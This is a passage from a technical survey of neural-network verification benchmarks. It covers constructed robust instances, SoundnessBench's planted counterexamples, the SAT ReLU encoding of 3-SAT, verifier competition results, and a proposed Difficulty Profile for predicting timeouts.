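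The order of splits matters more as the number of pairs grows. A search that starts from the last minimum and works backwards discards half of the remaining pairs with each split, so it closes 32 pairs in 32 cases. Starting with the 16 minima of the first round instead creates 2^16 (65,536) cases, each of which still contains a minimum over 16 scores. MEAP instances can therefore distinguish a good branching order from a bad one, but they are a weak test of how a verifier that uses triangles handles the pairs they are named for.

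A control could check this by replacing each pair with one stable neuron whose output has the same range, from γ to γ + R. This would remove the mutually exclusive patterns but leave the minimum, and by the calculation above, the first bound would be the same. If verifiers took about as long on the control, the pairs would not be the cause of the difficulty.

A proof that an instance is robust doesn't show why it is hard to verify. The designer may attribute the difficulty to one relation when the verifier loses information elsewhere, and a developer who trusted that explanation could improve the wrong component. In MEAP, for example, a joint relaxation of each opposed pair would leave the triangle bound unchanged, while relaxing the minimum over both of its inputs together would remove the error.

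### Robustness proved at the corners

The input-corner constructor relies on convexity. The correct class always scores 0, and each competing class k scores h(x) − β, where

h(x) = c₁ ReLU(a₁ · x + b₁) + c₂ ReLU(a₂ · x + b₂) + …

and none of the coefficients c is negative. Each ReLU term is convex, so h is convex as well, and a convex function on a box always reaches its highest value at a corner. The constructor evaluates h at every corner, takes the largest value and sets β to that value plus a margin γ. No competing score can then rise above −γ.

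Only some of the inputs affect the scores, because the number of corners doubles with each active input. Ten active inputs give 1,024 corners and 20 give more than a million.

To make the instance hard, the constructor can place the bend of every ReLU at the centre of the box, which makes every neuron unstable. The triangles then lose information because different neurons reach their highest values at different corners. A small example is

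h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1].

At the corner (1, 1) the first term is 2 and the second is 0. At (1, −1) the values are reversed, and at the other two corners both are 0. The maximum of h is 2, so the constructor sets β = 2 + γ. The upper lines of the two triangles are (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Their sum, x₁ + 2, can reach 3, so the lower bound on the margin is γ − 1. Splitting on the first neuron proves the inactive case, but in the active case the upper bound on h is still 3, so the verifier has to split again.

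The 22 instances have between 16 and 4,096 ReLU terms, and the sum of the absolute weights in each term ranges from 0.0001 to 1,000,000. Multiplying the weights by a constant multiplies the relaxation error by the same constant, while γ stays fixed. Instances with very small weights can therefore be proved with the first bound. Once the error is far larger than γ, increasing the weights further adds little to the search but makes rounding errors more important.

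### Proofs that intervals can find

Constant-on-box embedding hides a network of any size behind a layer that ignores the perturbation. For an input coordinate that varies within [α, β], the layer computes

t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β).

Neither ReLU is active anywhere on that interval, so the output is always t. Doing this for every coordinate maps the whole box to a single point, so the network that follows produces the same scores for every input in the box. If the correct class has the highest score at that point, it has the highest score on the whole box. Troxell and colleagues vary the depth of the second network from 1 to 50 layers.

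Even the crudest verifier can find the short proof, however long and complex the network is. IBP finds that both ReLUs are inactive, computes a zero-width interval at t, and passes exact values through all the later layers, so apart from rounding, no neuron there is unstable. These instances test whether the software can load and process a deep network, but they hardly test its bounds or its search.

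The deep contractive constructor uses a limit on how fast the network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant λ if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most λ times as much. Each convolutional block in these networks has a constant λ below 1, so after D blocks a change of ε shrinks to at most λ^D ε. With λ = 0.9 and ten blocks, a change of 0.02 shrinks to at most about 0.007. The constructor sets the correct class's score at the centre of the box high enough that a change of this size can't cancel it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with such limits, calls this certification and distinguishes it from verification, because it yields a radius of guaranteed robustness without a separate verification program.

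The 50 instances have 2 to 10 blocks each, with λ between 0.70 and 0.98 and guaranteed margins as small as 0.0001. The constructor places 10% to 70% of the neurons near their switching point to make them unstable.

This instability has little effect on the proof, because the same argument applies to IBP. A layer's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any of its neurons. Interval arithmetic multiplies the largest interval width by at most this constant, and a ReLU never widens an interval, so the intervals shrink at least as fast as λ^D. In exact arithmetic, one pass of IBP therefore proves every instance whose certificate comes from the individual layers' Lipschitz constants, however many neurons are unstable.

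### Exact radius and attention

The exact-radius constructor starts with an ordinary small ReLU network with 50 inputs and two hidden layers of up to 100 neurons each. A mixed-integer program then finds the smallest input change that would let another class's score match the correct class's score. The size of that change is the exact radius, and the network is robust on any smaller box around the input. Troxell and colleagues set ε to a fraction of this radius, from 0.5 up to at least 0.9999, so the hardest boxes almost reach a counterexample.

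The method works only where a mixed-integer solver can finish, which limits network size. The answer depends on that solver being correct, but not on the verifiers under test. These instances are probably closer to ordinary ones than the rest of the collection, because their networks have no built-in structure to exploit.

Two constructors cover attention, the operation that lets each item in a transformer's input sequence draw on the others. An attention layer gives every pair of items a weight and outputs weighted averages. In the fixed-ordering constructor, the proof first shows that the highest-scoring item in each row stays the same throughout the box. It then bounds how far the layer's output can move, and the constructor makes the initial margin large enough to absorb that movement. The bound doesn't depend on the highest-scoring items staying the same, so the robustness proof doesn't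 need the first step.

The dominant-key constructor uses linear attention, which replaces the exponentials in standard attention with simpler products. One item in each row always gets at least ρ times the combined weight of all the others, so with ρ = 9 it keeps at least 90% of the weight. The output therefore stays close to that item's value, and the initial margin is again large enough to cover how much the output can still move.

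Some fixed-ordering instances have a starting margin only 0.001% above what the proof requires. Their true minimum margin could be much larger than the proof guarantees, because the proof adds up several worst cases that may never occur together.

### Polynomial networks

The polynomial constructor uses networks with two classes and one hidden layer, whose neurons raise their weighted sums to a power d. The margin is then a polynomial in the inputs, and the decision boundary is the set of points where it equals zero. To place a box close to this boundary, the constructor

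1. draws a random line through the input space and solves for a point p where it crosses the boundary;
2. moves every coordinate of p by 0.02, each in the direction that increases the margin, to get the centre x₀;
3. sets ε to 0.02 − δ, so that p lies just outside the box by a buffer of δ;
4. searches the box for any other part of the boundary and discards the instance if it finds one.

The last step is a numerical search from 50 starting points, so this constructor's labels rest on weaker evidence than the others.

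Troxell and colleagues started from a baseline of 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, degree 10 and δ = 0.005, and varied one parameter at a time. They ran α,β-CROWN on five instances per configuration, for up to 300 seconds each.

| Setting varied | Value | Proved (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 2 to 16 | 5 at each even degree |
| | 18 | 4 |
| | 20 | 3 |
| | 22 | 2 |
| Buffer δ | 0.005 | 5 |
| | 0.001 | 4 |
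| | 0.0001 | 1 |

Changing the number of inputs from 50 to 300, or the number of hidden neurons from 50 to 500, caused no timeouts. Successful runs averaged between 6 and 10 seconds in every setting, including the hardest. α,β-CROWN either proved an instance quickly or timed out.

A smaller buffer also means a larger box, so the effects of box size and closeness to the boundary overlap. Reducing δ from 0.005 to 0.001 enlarges ε by more than a quarter, from 0.015 to 0.019. The next reduction enlarges ε by less than 5%, to 0.0199, yet the number of proofs fell from four to one. Closeness to the boundary is therefore the likelier cause of that drop.

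The effect of degree has a theoretical explanation. In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) use the Euclidean distance degree to measure how complicated it is to find the nearest boundary point. This is the number of solutions, including complex ones, to the equations that such a point must satisfy. Their formulas contain powers of d − 1, so the number of solutions rises with the degree d.

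A separate run on 22 selected instances suggests that difficulty also depends on whether the degree is odd or even. At δ = 0.005, α,β-CROWN proved all 12 instances with an even degree, including one of degree 22, and timed out on all four with an odd degree (17, 19, 19 and 21). NeuralSAT also timed out on those four, although the Euclidean distance degree would rank the degree-22 instance as harder than any of them. An even power is convex, while an odd power bends downwards for negative values and upwards for positive ones, which makes it harder to enclose between two lines. The verifiers' treatment of odd powers may therefore matter more than the geometry of the boundary. Four instances are too few to confirm this, and the runs that varied the degree systematically include no odd degrees.

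### Outcomes by constructor

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on the 225 instances with a limit of 600 seconds each, or 360 for the polynomial networks. Each cell in the table gives the number of instances proved and the average time, counting a timeout as the full limit. A dash means the tool did not support the network's operations.

| Constructor | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
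|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEAP | 14 | 13 (70 s) | 2 (508 s) | 6 (510 s) | 14 (21 s) | – |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 (242 s) | 19 (229 s) | 27 (127 s) | 19 (99 s) | 24 (136 s) |
| Input corners | 22 | 19 (170 s) | 12 (274 s) | 19 (161 s) | 19 (94 s) | – |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 (177 s) | 34 (168 s) | 35 (236 s) | 36 (134 s) | 31 (204 s) |
| Constant on box | 5 | 5 (4 s) | 5 (6 s) | 5 (5 s) | 5 (4 s) | – |
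| Deep contractive | 50 | 50 (61 s) | 50 (8 s) | 50 (232 s) | 50 (4 s) | 50 (2 s) |
| Dominant-key attention | 18 | 18 (96 s) | – | 18 (70 s) | – | – |
| Fixed-ordering attention | 17 | 17 (138 s) | – | 17 (140 s) | 17 (6 s) | – |
| Polynomial | 22 | 16 (111 s) | – | 11 (140 s) | 0 (360 s) | – |

MEAP separates the tools most clearly. PyRAT proved all 14 instances and α,β-CROWN all but one, while NeuralSAT proved fewer than half and Marabou only two. Since α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share a bounding library, their different results fit the idea that the order of splits matters on these instances. Troxell and colleagues don't report which neurons each tool split, which would be needed to confirm this. The results also don't show whether PyRAT's zonotopes help at the pairs, at the minimum or at both.

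On the paired-bias networks, by contrast, the number of instances solved differs by at most five among the five tools. If all ten of PyRAT's failures ran to the time limit, its 36 successes averaged about four seconds each. Many of these instances are probably so easy that the first bounds prove them, and others so hard that splitting rarely helps within ten minutes. This mix would be expected if the range of Γ includes both extremes. Intermediate values would distinguish the tools better.

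The tools rank differently on the exact-radius instances, with NeuralSAT first and nnenum second, both ahead of α,β-CROWN. Some failures there were not timeouts. When the box came within 0.1% of the exact radius, some tools reported counterexamples that don't exist. PyRAT failed on 12 of the 31 instances, but it averaged 99 seconds per instance, so at most five of those runs could have lasted the full 600 seconds. The others must have ended early without a proof.

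All five tools proved all 50 contractive instances, as expected if a single pass of intervals is enough, but their average times range from 2 seconds for nnenum to 232 seconds for NeuralSAT. Since the proof is easy, most of that difference must come from how the programs prepare the problem and which methods they try first. The constant-on-box instances were also easy for every tool that could read them.

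Every tool that could read the attention instances proved all of them, so these instances separate tools only by the operations they support. The attention, contractive and constant-on-box networks make up 90 of the 225 instances (40%), and they are not yet difficult to verify. The constructors' settings could be raised further, but deeper contractive and constant-on-box networks could still be proved with intervals.

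The times also depend on the hardware. Troxell and colleagues ran everything on a server with 32 CPU cores. With a GPU, α,β-CROWN might solve more of the instances that need a long search, and its ranking against PyRAT or nnenum could change.

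## Instances with known answers that expose wrong verdicts

Every instance in VeriStress-GT is robust, so a program that always answered UNSAT would be right on all 225. Catching false proofs requires instances that have counterexamples. Ordinary benchmarks expose a false proof only when some tool finds a counterexample, so a wrong UNSAT on a hard instance goes undetected if every other verifier times out and every attack fails. In the 2023 competition, for example, no entrant had a counterexample to any of Marabou's unsound ViT proofs.

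One way to catch wrong verdicts is to have verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check. Existing work on this is tied to particular verifiers, so it can't test the rest. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead built *SoundnessBench* from false properties with known counterexamples that attacks were likely to miss. Any verifier that reports UNSAT on such an instance has a bug.

### Training a network to be wrong at one point

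Zhou and colleagues built the instances from synthetic data. They drew random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates and assigned each input one of two labels at random. They put a box with ε = 0.2 or 0.5 around each input so that no boxes overlapped. Each network has 20 boxes. In ten of them, they chose a counterexample p by moving every coordinate of the input up or down by at least 98% of ε, which puts p close to a corner of the box. The network must give p the wrong label t and give the correct label y everywhere else that an attack searches.

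Training minimises the sum of two losses, L = L_CEX + L_adv. The first is the average over the planted points of

max(0, f_y(p) − f_t(p) + λ), with λ = 0.01.

If the correct class scores 1.20 at p and the wrong class 1.00, the loss is 0.21. It falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, and a larger lead brings no further benefit. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, would keep rewarding a larger lead, which Zhou and colleagues found made the planted points more obvious to attacks. (Their printed formula appears to take the two scores at different inputs, but the condition it has to enforce needs both at p.)

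The second loss, L_adv, covers all 20 boxes. In each round of training, a PGD attack searches every box for a point that the network gets wrong. L_adv is the average cross-entropy loss on the points from the 300 most recent attacks on each box. Keeping old points matters because the two losses conflict. When a box contains a planted error, correcting the network in one place tends to bring back an error that training had already fixed elsewhere.

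Both devices were necessary. With both in place, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten planted points stayed hidden from attacks on four small convolutional networks. Without the margin in the first loss, the average was at most 1.2. When training kept only the latest attack point, or the latest ten, no planted point stayed hidden.

The resulting networks mislabel only a small region around each planted point. The average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly labelled point was 0.00026 on one network with ε = 0.5 and 0.00073 on another with ε = 0.2.

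### Stronger attacks and false proofs

The benchmark has 26 networks and started with 260 planted counterexamples, all of which the trained networks misclassified as intended. Zhou and colleagues then searched for them with PGD, running 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Training had used at most 150 of each for PGD steps and starting points. Of the planted counterexamples, 206 (79%) stayed hidden from these stronger attacks. Four networks had four or fewer left, including one with none.

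They tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. The published percentages convert to these numbers of false proofs, with α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT splitting on neurons:

| Network type | Networks | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 12 | 106 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 4 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
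| Convolutional, average pooling | 4 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Convolutional, tanh | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Convolutional, sigmoid | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned no wrong verdicts, though neither could read the vision transformers. α,β-CROWN returned seven wrong verdicts and NeuralSAT returned four when they split input ranges instead of neurons.

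Zhou and colleagues traced the errors on average pooling to auto_LiRPA, the bounding library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share. Average pooling slides a window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their mean. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. In a row of five pixels, a three-pixel window has three positions if it moves one pixel at a time, but only one if it moves three. The library gave no warning that its bounds were for the wrong operation. Its developers used the test cases to fix the error.

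On one of the average-pooling networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs for all nine false properties, so comparing their verdicts would not have exposed the errors.

The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown. Its developers suspect the way it works with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine.

### How much a clean record proves

A verifier can pass this test by failing to prove anything. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made no false claims on the vision transformers, but they also proved none of the ordinary instances (those without a planted counterexample) on those networks, so the result is almost no evidence of soundness. Their lack of false claims is stronger evidence on the convolutional ReLU networks with one convolutional layer, where both tools proved nearly half of the ordinary instances.

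Zhou and colleagues measured the test's sensitivity by deliberately adding bugs to the two tools. One bug shrank the input box and the computed ranges of the neurons towards their values at the centre of the box. It produced a false proof only when the shrinkage reached a threshold between 26% and 50%, depending on the network and tool. The planted points lie within 2% of the edge, so much smaller shrinkages already leave them outside the box that the verifier searches. With these smaller shrinkages, the verifier probably still ran out of time because the rest of the box was too hard to verify.

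Another bug randomly discarded a share of the new cases at each step of branch and bound. It produced a false proof only when the share reached 38% to 45%. Each split creates two cases, so discarding a share β multiplies the number of open cases by about 2(1 − β) per round. At β = 0.1 this factor is 1.8, and the search still grows too fast to finish. At β = 0.45 it is 1.1, which is slow enough for the verifier to run out of cases and report UNSAT. The benchmark could therefore fail to expose a bug that discards one case in ten. Easier instances would expose more such bugs, which is a good reason to use small networks and low-dimensional inputs, as Zhou and colleagues did.

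Verifiers can also find hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found four of the 11 on the sigmoid networks by splitting input ranges. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating the training with stronger attacks as verifiers adopt them.

### A published answer key

The original benchmark mixes ten ordinary instances with the planted ones on each network, so that developers cannot assume every property is false. The 2025 competition version lacks this protection. Its description, reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, states that all instances are SAT and that any UNSAT report probably indicates a bug.

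A developer who reads this can avoid every penalty by never letting the tool answer UNSAT on that benchmark. The tool would then pass a soundness test even if it were unsound. It would still need to find a real counterexample to score, but it could spend the whole time limit on attacks and compute no bounds.

Three tools scored on the 50 instances. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found counterexamples for all 50. In the original experiment, it had found under 4% of the counterexamples on the plain convolutional networks, so either the new ones were easier to find or the tool's attack suited them better. NeuralSAT found 30 counterexamples and reported 12 proofs, while CORA found none and reported 18 proofs.

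All 30 of these proofs contradict both the answer key and a counterexample from α,β-CROWN, yet the competition's main scoring gave NeuralSAT and CORA full credit for them. That scoring relied on rerunning each counterexample rather than on the answer key, and these counterexamples apparently failed to violate the property exactly. A second scoring allowed an error of one millionth. Under it, NeuralSAT's total of wrong answers rose by 12 and CORA's by 18, so the 30 proofs were almost certainly counted as wrong. Using the answer key would have made them wrong under both scorings. The organisers wrote in 2025 that they would explore using it, and the 2026 report repeats the plan.

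The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks, and its description no longer gives the answers away. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Accepted UNSAT answers | Accepted SAT answers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

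Five tools each have exactly 14 accepted UNSAT answers, which suggests that 14 of the properties are true and the other 46 are false. Tools also receive penalties for SAT answers without a valid counterexample, so NeuralSAT's eight penalties are not necessarily for false proofs.

The mixture is an improvement, but if the true properties are easy and the false ones are hard, a developer can still avoid most penalties by accepting only quick proofs. SuperSimple proved 11 of the 14 apparently true properties without splitting, while its attack found none of the counterexamples. Preventing this strategy would require true properties that take as long to prove as the false ones take to refute.

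### Turning a logic formula into a network

SAT ReLU, which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed, has known answers of both kinds. Its 100 networks encode random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable and half not. Each formula has v true-or-false variables and c clauses, and each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false makes every clause true.

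The network has one input per variable, a single hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and two outputs. Each input ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A counterexample is an input where the first output y₁ is at least 1 and the second output y₂ is at most 0. The property is SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The competition reports give these sizes but not the weights, so the weights below are one choice that fits.

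Take three variables and two clauses:

(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃).

Each clause gets a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Writing "not x" as 1 − x, each neuron subtracts the sum of its clause's three terms from 1:

- n₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) = ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)
- n₂ = ReLU(1 − (1 − x₁) − (1 − x₂) − x₃) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1)

The first output is y₁ = 1 − n₁ − n₂. At (0, 0, 1) the first clause is false, so n₁ = 1 and y₁ = 0. At (1, 0, 0) both clauses are true, so both neurons output 0 and y₁ = 1.

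This half of the network is not enough, because the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. At (½, ½, ½), both neurons output 0 and y₁ is again 1. The same happens for every 3-SAT formula, since three terms of ½ add up to more than 1, so every formula would appear satisfiable without a further check.

The second output rejects such inputs. It adds up, over all the variables,

ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1).

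This expression is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, with a peak of ½ at xᵢ = ½. At (½, ½, ½), y₂ is 1.5, so the point is not a counterexample. At (1, 0, 0), y₂ is 0, so the point is a counterexample and the instance is SAT. The example uses two neurons for the clauses and two for each of the three variables, for a total of 2 + 2 × 3 = 8.

This check fails when a verifier relaxes each neuron separately. The input to ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) ranges over [−1, 1], so the upper bound in its triangle relaxation is xᵢ. At xᵢ = ½, the relaxation allows an output of ½ where the true output is 0, and y₂ can then be 0. The point with every variable at ½ therefore looks like a counterexample for every formula, satisfiable or not. With these weights, no sound verifier that relaxes neurons separately can prove an instance UNSAT without splitting.

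### What NP-completeness implies

3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that checking whether an assignment satisfies a formula is quick, and that any other problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated quickly into 3-SAT. An algorithm that solved every 3-SAT formula quickly would therefore make all of these problems fast to solve.

The encoding extends this result to neural networks. It turns a 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network with only c + 2v hidden neurons, so a verifier that handled every ReLU network in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) would also solve every 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. No such verifier exists, even for networks with a single hidden layer, unless all NP problems can be solved in polynomial time.

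NP-completeness describes the worst case as problems grow. It doesn't make any particular instance hard, because a program can store that instance's answer and return it immediately. It also doesn't establish the size at which difficulty begins or how common hard cases are among trained networks. The networks in VeriStress-GT that ignore the perturbation belong to the same NP-complete class, yet a single interval pass verifies them at a depth of 50 layers.

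The average difficulty of instances depends on how they are sampled. Two ways of sampling random formulas can give very different average running times, even though the worst case is the same for both.

### Where random formulas are hard

A random clause with three different variables rules out one assignment in eight, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is

2^v × (7/8)^c.

Formulas with 100 variables and 100 clauses have about 2 × 10²⁴ solutions on average. With 500 clauses, the average is about 13, even though most such formulas have no solutions, because a few have many.

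For large random formulas, the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is abrupt. Almost all are satisfiable below about 4.27 clauses per variable, and almost none are above that ratio. Search programs tend to take longest near the threshold. Formulas well below it have so many solutions that a search usually finds one quickly. When the ratio is well above the threshold, each choice of a variable's value restricts many others, so contradictions appear sooner and the search can abandon a case early. Unsatisfiable formulas above the threshold still become very hard as they grow, but less quickly than those close to it.

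Manino varied the number of variables from 2 to 100 and the number of clauses from one to five times the number of variables. If the ratios of clauses to variables were spread evenly between 1 and 5, only about 15% of the formulas would fall between 4 and 4.6. The unsatisfiable half can't be spread this way, because a large random formula with a ratio of 2 or 3 is almost always satisfiable. Those 50 formulas must have few variables or ratios near or above the satisfiability threshold. A formula with ten variables is easy whatever its ratio, because there are only 1,024 assignments to try.

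The size of the networks also limits the size of the formulas. The largest network has about 35,000 parameters, according to the competition's overview. A formula with 100 variables at the threshold would need 627 hidden neurons and, counting every weight, about 65,000 parameters, so the largest formula near the threshold can have only about 73 variables. An ordinary SAT solver solves random formulas of this size in a fraction of a second. Some are still hard for verifiers because the encoding turns a small logic problem into one with continuous inputs and loose relaxations.

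### Results on SAT ReLU

Both competitions used 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas. A dash means that the tool did not enter that year:

| Tool | 2025: UNSAT | 2025: SAT | 2025: penalties | 2026: UNSAT | 2026: SAT | 2026: penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Bright | – | – | – | 50 | 50 | 0 |
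| CORA | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 9 | 50 | 0 | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| ACT | – | – | – | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV | 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| n2v | – | – | – | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 10 | 33 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| nnenum | 9 | 35 | 0 | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | – | 31 | 34 | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 42 |

The satisfiable formulas no longer separate most of the tools. In 2026, eight of the 13 found all 50 counterexamples, and two more found 49. The tools differ much more on the unsatisfiable formulas, where five proved all 50 and six proved three or fewer. The benchmark is too easy to rank the strongest verifiers, but it still distinguishes them from tools that are good mainly at finding counterexamples.

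SobolBox shows how a tool can avoid penalties without getting better at proofs. Its 33 penalties in 2025 left it with a score of −4,850. In 2026 its developer added a search mode for binary inputs. This mode never reports UNSAT, and it found 49 counterexamples without a penalty. Half of the formulas are unsatisfiable, so this strategy can solve at most half of the benchmark, but it could have earned full marks on the 2025 version of SoundnessBench.

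Agate's developer attributes the tool's poor results partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out, so its 42 penalties do not show that it gave wrong verdicts.

SuperSimple's 31 accepted UNSAT answers are more suspicious than its penalties. It relaxes neurons separately and never splits, so if the benchmark's weights behave like those in the example, it shouldn't be able to prove any of these instances. The relaxed upper bound on y₁ is exactly 1, the value a counterexample needs. A program that rounds this bound down slightly, or treats "at least 1" as "more than 1", would wrongly report UNSAT. An answer key can't detect this error on unsatisfiable formulas, because UNSAT is the correct answer there. The same error on satisfiable formulas could also explain some of the 14 penalties.

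## Measuring what makes an instance hard

In the 2026 competition, PyRAT proved 39 of the 50 unsatisfiable SAT ReLU formulas and ACT proved one. A running time or a timeout therefore depends on both the verifier and the instance. Which of two instances is harder can also depend on the verifier. In Troxell and colleagues' experiments on polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN proved a degree-2 instance in 8 seconds and a degree-22 instance in 34 seconds. NeuralSAT proved the same degree-22 instance in 45 seconds but timed out on the degree-2 instance after 360 seconds.

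König found similar disagreement on a larger scale. Of 2,500 MNIST instances on ReLU networks, 1,913 were solved by at least one of five CPU verifiers, but only 42 were solved by all five. Software errors and memory limits explain part of the difference.

Troxell and colleagues propose describing the instance alone with five quantities, which they call the Difficulty Profile. Anyone can calculate them from the network, the box and the property, without access to a verifier's internal workings. Each is meant to capture a different reason why a proof might take long.

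### The five parts of the Difficulty Profile

Swisa and Katz's two-neuron network is small enough to work out all five by hand. With the threshold of 0.6, its margin is

μ(x) = 0.6 + ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1].

A real profile uses many sample points, some spread evenly over the box and others close to its boundary, but four are enough here. In the table, g is the gradient of the margin, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and ‖g‖₂² is the sum of their squares.

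| Sample (x₁, x₂) | Margin | Gradient g | ‖g‖₁² / ‖g‖₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.8 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.5) | 1.2 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.6 | (1, 1) | 2 |

The smallest sampled margin, M = min μ(xᵢ), is 0.6. A small positive value suggests a counterexample may be close, and a negative value means at least one sampled point is a counterexample.

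The relative interval gap compares M with L, the lower bound on the margin from interval bound propagation (IBP):

G = (M − L) / (|M| + η),

where η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. IBP gives L = −0.4 for this network, so G = 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

The unstable fraction, U, is the share of neurons whose interval range includes both negative and positive values. Both neurons are unstable here, so U = 1. In the three-neuron layer from Li and Nguyen's example, U = 2/3. For smooth activation functions, U is the share of neurons whose slope changes by more than a set threshold over the interval.

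Local-region complexity is meant to capture how many pieces the box must be cut into before the margin is nearly linear on each. Finding the smallest such number is impractical, so Troxell and colleagues count gradients instead. They divide each sampled gradient by the largest gradient size on the box, round the result to a grid of width τ, and take

A = ln(number of different rounded gradients).

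The samples have three different gradients, which remain different on a grid of width 0.1, so A = ln 3, or about 1.10. A linear margin has only one gradient, which gives A = 0.

The effective gradient dimension estimates how many inputs the margin depends on at a typical point:

d = average of ‖g‖₁² / (‖g‖₂² + η) over the samples.

A gradient spread equally over r inputs contributes r. The average in the table is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.

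### How the parts relate to timeouts

Troxell and colleagues computed the profile for their 225 constructed instances and for two competition benchmarks, MNIST_fc and oval21. They scored each part of the profile by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen timeout has a higher value than a randomly chosen solved instance, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The smallest margin should score below 0.5 if it helps predict timeouts, because instances with small margins are supposed to be hard.

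These AUCs pool all the benchmarks, so a part can score well just because its values differ between an easy family and a hard one. Suppose one family has 50 instances and no timeouts, while another has 50 instances of which 25 time out. If U is always higher in the hard family but unrelated to timeouts within it, the AUC is

(50 × 1 + 25 × 0.5) / 75 ≈ 0.83.

This looks like a strong result, but U would not help predict which instances in the hard family time out. Scores within each family would be more informative.

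Troxell and colleagues also grouped the instances by both U and d. When d was small, the timeout rate hardly changed with U. This may be because, when the margin depends on few inputs, a verifier can divide their ranges until most neurons become stable.

The input-corner instances have A = 0 and d close to 0, yet verifiers slow down or time out on them as G grows. Troxell and colleagues conclude that these instances are structurally simple and isolate the effect of loose bounds. But the low d may be misleading. Wherever the gradient isn't zero, ‖g‖₁² is at least as large as ‖g‖₂², so the ratio is at least 1, apart from the effect of η. A d near 0 therefore means that the margin was flat, or almost flat, at nearly every sample. A sum of ReLUs that bend at the centre of the box would not usually be flat there, so the samples may have missed the regions where the neurons are active.

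The mirrored pairs show that unstable neurons can make an instance very hard even when d is zero. With k pairs, the margin is 1/4 at every input, so M = 1/4, A = 0 and d = 0. Two of every three neurons are unstable, so U = 2/3. These four values are the same for one pair as for 20, and only G changes, from 8 to 160. But a verifier that relaxes neurons separately needs two cases for one pair and 1,048,576 for 20.

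U does not capture the difference because it is the fraction of neurons that are unstable. Troxell and colleagues considered using the number instead, but chose the fraction to make networks of different sizes comparable. The number is more relevant to the length of a search, since it limits how deep the tree of cases can go.

### Two diagnoses

Troxell and colleagues use the profile to explain particular failures. The last 16 of the 90 MNIST_fc instances have a G of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest. The researchers suggest that extremely loose interval bounds are the main obstacle on these instances.

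Dividing by the margin complicates this explanation. G is 200,000 if intervals lose 2 units and the smallest sampled margin is 0.00001, but it is also 200,000 if they lose 20,000 units and the margin is 0.1. Separate values of M and L would distinguish these cases.

Interval bounds can also be very loose on an instance that is easy for other methods. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(1000x + 2000) for x in [−1, 1], and the margin is 0.01 plus the difference between their outputs. The difference is always zero, but IBP's lower bound on it is −2,000, so G is again 200,000. Both neurons are stable, so linear bound propagation finds the exact margin immediately. A high G therefore doesn't show that α,β-CROWN's own bounds are loose.

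Even if the diagnosis is right, it applies to a minority of the failures. With a 360-second limit, each of the five verifiers left between 43 and 55 of the 90 instances unsolved.

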